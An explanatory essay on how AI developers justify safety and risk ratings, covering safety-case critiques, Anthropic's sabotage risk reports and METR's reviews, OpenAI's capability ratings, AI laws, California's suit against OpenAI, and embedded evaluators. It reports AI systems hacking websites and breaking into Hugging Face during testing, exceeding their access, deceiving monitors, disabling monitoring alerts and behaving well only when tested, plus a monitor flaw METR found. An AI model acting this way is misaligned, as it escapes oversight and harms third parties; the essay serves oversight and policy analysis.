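The 69% is confidence that the argument works, which is different from the probability that Gemini is safe, because Gemini could be harmless for reasons that aren't in the argument.

Someone still has to choose a subjective probability for each piece of evidence and each side-claim. Assurance 2.0 also lets an analyst multiply a result by a correction factor or override it, for example to reflect remaining doubts. Unless the analyst records the change, it is another undisclosed adjustment.

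Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models play the experts and revise their estimates in rounds, so that others can repeat the process. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, though, and models trained on similar text may make the same errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the final numbers have little significance and are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument. Practitioners are more sceptical. In interviews with 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

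### The criticism from York

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York say they think the problem starts before anyone assesses confidence. They object that AI developers and researchers mostly use safety cases to justify deploying a model that already exists. In other safety-critical industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

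Feakins and colleagues also complain that some AI safety cases attach evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them. The reviewers found the same fault in the Gemini case. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in nuclear power and aviation, but that this record doesn't support AI safety cases unless the researchers adopt those industries' methods. They warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its writers already believed.

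The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers choose the strength of a wing, whereas language models acquire many abilities in training that nobody specifically chose. Development records may therefore reveal less about a model than about an aircraft, so a model's safety case has to rely more on tests. But the records would at least show whether the developer is trying to add abilities that, according to its safety case, the model lacks. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so Google DeepMind had a commercial reason to increase it. Its safety case was supposed to cover Gemini's immediate successors for four months, but it included no measurable conditions for when it would stop applying.

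### Testing whether the decision-maker understands the case

A company can now use AI to write a coherent safety case that none of its staff understands. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that whoever approves a system should also have to show that they understand the basis for the decision.

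The decision-maker would write a Personal Understanding Statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. They would have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. Proposed tests include defending the case without help from AI and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by AI.

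Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so in the statement the decision-maker separates what they understand directly from what they take on trust. They must justify that trust, list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The officials who signed the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports carefully would have had to admit that or write something false.

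The researchers tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose chief executive wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp could not rely on Google DeepMind's safety case because the case assumed Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The reviewers had also defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

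The researchers concluded that the Gemini case was arguably not an inability case, because it depended on human controls to keep the model from doing harm. They also doubted that inability arguments would remain viable for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

After working through the problems, RobotCorp would decide whether to invest in better controls and gather more evidence, instead of approving the coding assistant. But its draft safety case also contained an unexplained target of 1 in 10,000, which the team listed as a defeater because nobody had derived it.

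The trial did not show whether the method can tell people who understand a case from people who do not, because nobody took the tests the team designed. Barrett and colleagues expect predictions to be especially informative. A reviewer could score some of these, for instance by asking the chief executive what would happen if one monitor failed and then switching that monitor off in a trial run. Reviewers would find it harder to decide what should count as good grounds for trust in a large company, where the chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

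## How Anthropic and OpenAI rate their own models

Google DeepMind published an argument about one model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, in which it rates the danger its models pose and defends the rating. In August 2026 it raised one of those ratings from "very low" to "low". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models' capabilities, and has given a model a higher rating because it could not rule that rating out.

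### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's first risk report was a practice run that decided nothing about a release. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, present it as an account of the existing risk, not as a safety case. It covers sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For the model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and relied on three general claims:

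1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The report then goes through nine routes to disaster, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It often gives specific evidence. For example, the SHADE-Arena test required the model to complete an innocent task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admitted that it might not have drawn out the model's full ability on such tests, and that it did not understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a probability.

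Later documents kept the category and added qualifications. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called the risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests.) In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also said "very low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), quotes a longer version of that rating, which puts the risk above that of models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can therefore see that the rated risk rose within the category, but not by how much.

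Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, changed the rating category to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

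Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that models under evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

The late discovery of the hacking may matter more to the rating than the hacking itself. Much of Anthropic's reassurance rests on the claim that it would probably have noticed a problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If the company's monitoring would catch 90% of such problems, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would catch only half, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2.6%. Anthropic could therefore have had good reason to raise the rating even if it had learned nothing new about its models' aims.

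### What "low" means

The definitions that Mowshowitz discusses from the August report describe kinds of misalignment, not levels of risk. For example, misalignment can be known or unknown, and pervasive or limited to certain contexts. The system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 don't give a probability for "low" in their summaries either.

Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But it gives the inputs in words, not numbers. It describes severe unknown pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader could reasonably take these to mean 1% and 80%, which gives a 0.2% chance of misalignment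 that safeguards fail to contain, or 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%, about eleven times as much.

According to Mowshowitz, the claims in the report together support a rating of "very low", and Anthropic then chose "low" out of caution. Like the tank engineer, Anthropic adjusted the result by judgement, but unlike her, it recorded the original result and the reason for the change, and it raised the rating against its own commercial interest. It did not say how much uncertainty it had added.

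Mowshowitz also noted that the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone tampering with the training data, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the total includes this risk, the overall rating could not have been "very low", even without the incidents. Anthropic may be using "low" more loosely for this risk than for the total, but nobody can tell without definitions.

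Most of the report reaches the third degree of explanation, because it gives reasons but the company keeps some of the data private. The last step, which reduces eight claims to a one-word rating, reaches only the second degree.

Even careful readers switch between the two categories. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 is "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed conclusions. The difference seemed stylistic in October 2025, but ten months later it was Anthropic's headline finding.

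### What METR saw and what it disputed

For the pilot, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out that the model had reached its threshold for dangerous autonomy. The public version left out details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, and of how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR thought those cuts were reasonable. Only a few of the omitted details mattered to its assessment, mainly an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which METR could not verify.

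METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. If training punishes such text, a model may learn to act on bad intentions without writing them down, and a monitor that reads the text will miss them. Anthropic first replied that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

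Nothing suggests that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone. But the claim that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning depends heavily on that text, and the error remained until an outsider asked a specific question. To check for misrepresentation, METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview one volunteer, whose account was broadly consistent. One interview would be a weak check on a company that did want to mislead.

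METR accepted the pilot's conclusion but not all the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 can't conceal its plans on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test may not be a complex task. A model could learn in training to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, without reasoning about it in words. The alignment tests, which the third claim (about dangerous goals) relies on, would then be less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the fact that Opus 4 was not very capable.

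That agreement is some evidence for the rating, but it is partly a separate judgement that reached the same result. A reviewer is freer to add its own reasons than the judges in *EcoFactor* were, because the question is whether the risk is low, not whether Anthropic argued well. However, METR's extra reasons become weaker as models improve. "Not very capable" was a fair description of Opus 4 but would not be a fair description of Mythos 5.

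METR's draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR also asked for evidence that would make later ratings easier to test:

- an account of how Anthropic decided how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data;
- a fuller record of incidents, so that "we found nothing concerning" would mean more;
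- trials of the monitors on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, or on incidents people had already found;
- tests of whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use;
- predictions of a new model's performance, made in advance.

METR also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. The nuclear licensing board had to work out for itself whether the 95% pilot-avoidance estimate was evidence of this kind.

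Later reviewers had different amounts of access. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public did not, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter. It was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic's new arrangements for embedded evaluators did not yet apply to the reviewers. METR therefore had more evidence for the Opus 4.6 report, which was a practice report, than for the August report, in which the rating changed. Mowshowitz adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

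Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's August review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Readers can't see a review that a company has blocked, so favourable reviews are weaker evidence when the company has a veto. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that Anthropic has not used its veto to block unfavourable reviews.

### Whether a model can do AI research

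Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, also sets a threshold for automated AI research. The worry is that a model able to do its developers' work could make AI advance faster than anyone can make it safe. If a model is found not to have crossed the threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to apply the policy's requirements for models above it, so the company has a reason to want that finding.

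At first, Anthropic could cite research tasks that its models failed. By Opus 4.6, those tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), objects that the company went ahead based on a survey of its own employees. He also reports that Anthropic thought the model might come close to doing a junior engineer's whole job if it had the right software around it.

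Employees use the model every day on the work in question, so they have the private information and local understanding that Rae and Alexander look for in an expert. They can say whether the model replaced a junior colleague last week, but are less able to forecast whether it could do so in three months with better tools. They also work for the same company, mostly share a financial interest in the answer and talk to each other, so 20 employees who say "no" provide much less evidence than 20 independent experts would.

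Follow-up questions can bias a survey too. Suppose 5 out of 20 employees say the model could replace a junior researcher, and the company asks only those five whether they understood the question. Some may withdraw their answers, so the number of people who say "yes" can fall but can't rise. The company could avoid this bias by asking all 20, or by defining "junior researcher" precisely enough at the start that no follow-up is needed.

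By July 2026 Anthropic had several other measures. The Opus 5 system card has sections on the model's place on a capability trend, internal measures of how much AI has accelerated research, and task-based tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and had not produced a dramatic acceleration. For Opus 5.5, it reported measuring no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its rate of progress and cited outside testing as consistent with that finding.

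"Twice as fast" is far easier to dispute than "could replace a junior researcher", but the words "attributable" and "sustained" still cause problems. If a company doubles its pace after hiring staff and buying chips, someone has to judge how much of the increase is attributable to AI. Confirming that an increase is sustained also takes time. Suppose a capability index normally rises 1.5 points a month and each reading can be off by 2 points. If the pace doubles, the index will be only 1.5 points above the old trend after one month, which is within the error, and 4.5 points above it after three. A company could spend those months above the threshold while truthfully reporting that its measures had not shown a sustained increase.

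The measures can also disagree. The August report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. On Anthropic's capability index it was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz reckons is about a month of normal progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone had to decide how much weight to give each result. Mowshowitz thinks the index understates the model, while a sceptic could suspect that the test is noisy, because Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

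METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this threat. METR had more information than the public did. The August report kept the rating at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, sees less conviction behind that rating, because models now do too well on the best task-based tests for the results to be informative. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes" with Opus 5.

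The August report also updated the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects that a company would change a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. That can be reasonable, since early definitions are often clumsy. But a finding of "not crossed" is comparable with last year's only if the threshold is the same, so a cautious reader would ask for the model's result under both versions.

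### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates capabilities using defined categories. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

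In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this classification as a precaution. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first "Critical" model. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

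"We cannot rule out Critical" is a statement about the evidence as much as about the model. OpenAI could truthfully make it if it thought the chance that the model was Critical was 90%, or 5%, or if it had hardly begun testing. The statement was a good enough reason to restrict access in August, but it is nearly useless as a measurement.

### Why a warning needs less proof than a clearance

Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million in lost business, and releasing a dangerous model without them would lead to $1 billion of damage. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Evidence that leaves the chance at 5% is therefore enough to justify a "High" rating, even though the model is probably not dangerous. To justify a rating that lets the company leave the safeguards out, the evidence would have to bring the chance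 below 1%.

Anthropic reasons the same way about chemical and biological weapons. It says in the Opus 5 system card that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it "conservatively" assumes that Opus 5 can and applies protections. For novel weapons, it concludes that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold, and it has to support that conclusion with test results and a comparison with Mythos 5. It would be worrying if Anthropic left that conclusion unexplained, whereas leaving the assumption about known weapons unexplained would do little harm.

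This asymmetry lasts only until the company wants to release the model. The company then has to show that its safeguards work, rather than that the model is safe. That is also a claim of safety, and a cautious rating of the model does not support it. If the model in the example really is dangerous, safeguards that stop 90% of the damage leave an expected loss of $100 million, while safeguards that stop 99.9% leave $1 million.

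Anthropic says in its policy that once the necessary protections are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the company may discuss that question in less detail. This saves effort on a question that no longer affects the decision. But the August risk report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. During those months, assuming the models were dangerous gave no protection where the filter wasn't working. Anthropic raised its rating for known weapons because of the gap.

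Caution can also harm people outside the company. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's cyber filters will block some harmless requests, and a security team that can't use the model to find flaws in its own software may leave them for an attacker to exploit. The $10 million in the example would then be too low, and the threshold for imposing safeguards should be higher. And if a developer gives every new model the higher rating just in case, people can no longer use the rating to tell which models need urgent attention.

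### What would convince an expert, and what outsiders can audit

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will write strong safety cases for very powerful AI. He counts a case as strong if outsiders can audit it and it puts the company's total contribution to existential risk below about 0.25%. If AI systems that outperform top human experts arrive within four years, he gives companies less than a 20% chance of succeeding.

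Part of the difficulty is that the evidence from tests may not be strong enough. Greenblatt thinks that even if the tests went well, he might still put the chance that a model was scheming at around 3%. To lower that to 0.25%, a company would need further evidence that was about 13 times as likely to appear if the model was not scheming as if it was.

But he also says that an expert who spent a long time with all the evidence might become convinced that a system was safe, and that it could be substantially harder to turn that conviction into a thorough argument that outsiders can audit, with no important errors. A researcher who has read thousands of a model's transcripts may have good grounds for trusting it but no short way to explain them, like the inspector who can hear that a pump is failing. On this view, regulators who accept only what outsiders can audit will throw away much of the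 best evidence.

The chain-of-thought episode is the best reply to him. Anthropic's staff had access to everything, and the company still gave METR a wrong answer about its own training. Writing an argument down for a sceptical stranger passes on what the expert knows and also exposes what she has assumed. The more her confidence depends on long familiarity, the harder it is for her to notice those assumptions herself.

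Greenblatt could answer that METR found the problem by questioning insiders in confidence, which looks more like the work of his well-informed expert than a public audit. That seems right, and it suggests that such an expert's word should count if someone other than the company chooses her, she can demand answers, and she is free to publish her disagreement. Outsiders would still need a way to tell a discerning expert from a lenient one. The advance predictions that METR recommended would help if both the reviewers and the company made them.

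### Risk reports or safety cases

Greenblatt prefers analysing risk to writing safety cases because he expects companies to carry on even if they can't show that their models are safe. A pause long enough to fix the problem would ruin them commercially. A safety case has only one acceptable conclusion, that the model is safe, so a company that can't honestly reach it will either stretch the argument or not publish one. In a risk report, the company can state that the risk is 5%, or that it has gone up. He also worries that if researchers design tests for safety cases, nobody would act on a test that indicated danger. He would rather they produced clear evidence of danger, which might persuade governments or other companies, or worked out which safeguards reduce the risk most.

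Anthropic's August report supports him on one point, because it announced a higher risk than the report before it, and it is hard to imagine a safety case doing that. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of risk reports, was grateful that Anthropic disclosed alarming information it did not have to.

Defenders of safety cases can point out that Anthropic raised its risk rating in August and then released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. Both releases may have been sensible, since "low" may well be low enough. But in a safety case, the developer has to define "safe enough" in advance and stop if it can't meet that standard. A risk report can record any level of risk without committing anyone to act. The Nimrod's hazard log, for example, accurately recorded H73 as "Open" and "Unclassified" while the aircraft kept flying.

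If Greenblatt is right about how companies behave, a safety case would not have stopped them from releasing their models either, and the public would have learned less. His argument is much weaker where a regulator can refuse permission, as the nuclear licensing board did in Utah, because the company then cannot proceed without making its case. In the meantime, a developer could add the missing commitment to a risk report by defining "low" and "moderate" as ranges of probability and stating the rating at which it would withhold a model.

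## AI statutes, embedded evaluators and California's suit against OpenAI

Anthropic decides for itself what "low" risk means and how much of its reasoning to publish. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now limit that freedom, though none requires a developer to publish everything a reader would need to check a risk rating. California has sued OpenAI over its safety promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators examine their internal systems.

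### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of the detail about risk ratings is in a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what conditions would invalidate that justification. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro included no measurable conditions that would invalidate its justification.

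The public gets at most a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could therefore get the fourth degree of explanation for a rating, while everyone else gets only the second.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes an appendix to the chapter that requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". There are exceptions, such as when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information.

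To establish a breach over a wrong rating, the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to assess the risk properly or had misled the Commission. But a signatory that sent the AI Office a rating of "low" without explanation would break the code even if the model were harmless, because it had promised to give reasons.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish the framework they use to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

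According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must also summarise for California's emergency services office what they have found about any "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers may leave trade secrets and security details out of the public summaries, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator should therefore be able to find the basis of a redacted rating, unlike the inspector of the solvent tank.

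SB 53 also bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer publishes a catastrophic risk rating of "low" without defining "low". The state would struggle to prove the rating false, because the word could mean 0.01% or 3%. The state could more easily prove that the rating was misleading if the company's own staff had rated the risk "high", or if nobody had assessed it. To show that it had acted reasonably, the developer would then need a record of its reasoning.

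A vague rating is therefore harder to attack, but the company would find it harder to defend without a record of the reasoning behind it. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish a vague rating and keep the detailed reasoning in a private file, which would protect the company well but tell the public very little.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. New York's attorney general will be able to sue a large developer that fails to make required reports or makes false statements. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

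Illinois's SB 315 requires more outside checking. According to Charnock and colleagues, a large developer must publish its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and, from 2028, "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law.

An audit of compliance may not test the rating itself. Suppose a developer's framework lists 20 dangerous tasks and rates a model's risk "low" if the model fails at least 18. An auditor can confirm that the company ran all 20 tests and counted the failures correctly, without asking whether 18 failures are good evidence of low risk. TierOne's auditors made a similar mistake when they checked the bank's arithmetic more carefully than its property values. A reader also needs to know whether the auditor gave reasonable or limited assurance.

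### What California accuses OpenAI of

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

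The state makes two claims:

1. OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that the company made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
2. OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

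Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which could produce a far larger sum.

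Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes from the complaint. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive because the company had allegedly developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

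OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, which included strengthening its safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The Associated Press, IBTimes UK and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describe a case about broad assurances of safety. None of them reports a challenge to a risk rating or a claim under SB 53. Broad assurances can be harder to prove false than a rating. For example, L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying that their "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". Nobody can test that statement, so it would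 make a poor target for the suit, and the newspaper does not say that the suit attacks it.

### How a risk rating could enter such a case

A rating could be one of the misleading statements. Suppose a developer had published "risk of escape during testing: low, because our monitors would catch it" when its agents could switch the monitors off. The state could sue under SB 53, or call the statement fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law. The SB 53 claim would depend heavily on what the staff knew. If they learned of the flaw only later, the rating was wrong but may still have been honest and reasonable. If the developer had published only "low", the state would first have to obtain the company's files to find out whether the rating relied on the monitors.

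A court could also admit a high rating as evidence of what the company knew. The L.A. Times quotes the allegation that OpenAI chose "to test models it knew to be dangerous". A "High" or "Critical" rating for cybersecurity would help prove such knowledge, even if the company had assigned it only as a precaution.

A company that rates its models cautiously therefore gives a future opponent evidence that it knew of the risk, but if it rates them leniently, it may have to defend a misleading statement. Recording the reason for each rating reduces both problems. "High, because we have not finished testing" is weaker proof that the company knew its model was dangerous than "High" alone, and more useful to the staff who decide how to contain the model.

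### Two ways of letting evaluators in

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives more of the terms.

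OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, the day California sued it. It has agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine. The agreements differ, and Apollo has published the most detail about its own. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

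| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Apollo: selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR: records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: pre-approved models and documents. Goodfire: the internal workings of models |
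| Whom they can question | Staff generally, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Apollo and Transluce: staff OpenAI has approved, though assessors can ask for others |
| What they may publish | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, without prior approval | Apollo: two reports. Goodfire: some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| What the company can withhold | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

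METR is a charity that takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator that criticized a company could lose both. Anthropic requires that its embedded evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. It is less clear who pays for the work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion.

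Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosafety group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Knowing the evaluator's tier therefore helps a reader judge a claim that "an independent evaluator" agreed with a rating.

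### The critics of OpenAI's scheme

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program falls well short of this. She says the assessors' access is narrow, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

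Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

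It matters who chooses the interviewees, because only a few people may know about a flaw. Suppose three members of a 30-person team know that a monitor is unreliable. If an evaluator interviews ten members chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is 72%. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%. The company could leave out all three without meaning to hide anything, for example if a manager who doesn't know about the flaw recommends the most senior staff.

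Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. This protects OpenAI from having to answer for an employee's mistake or a misunderstanding, but an undocumented warning from one engineer may never reach the public. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

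### Can an evaluator's conclusion replace a public explanation?

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle in advance:

1. Which systems and practices can evaluators examine?
2. How can they gather information?
3. How long will the assessment last?
4. When will it take place?
5. What terms will govern it?
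6. What will the public learn?
7. Who hears about serious problems that the company does not fix?

The second, fifth and sixth questions matter most to whether the public can rely on a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees doing similar work, and to get whatever else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. They also want detailed public reports, with the supporting evidence, at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

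Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this on access and publication. Apollo's arrangement, with its four months and two reports, is further from it, partly because Charnock and colleagues think assessments should be continuous. A fixed assessment goes out of date when the company changes its models or monitors. OpenAI could answer that a short trial is a sensible way to start, and Charnock and colleagues accept pilots for untried kinds of assessment.

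The best argument for relying on embedded evaluators comes from a trial at Anthropic in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system mislabel an agent's activity, which would probably then go unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A member of the public could have read a complete written argument for the monitors' reliability without finding the flaw. For questions like this, a competent evaluator's conclusion may be better evidence than a published explanation.

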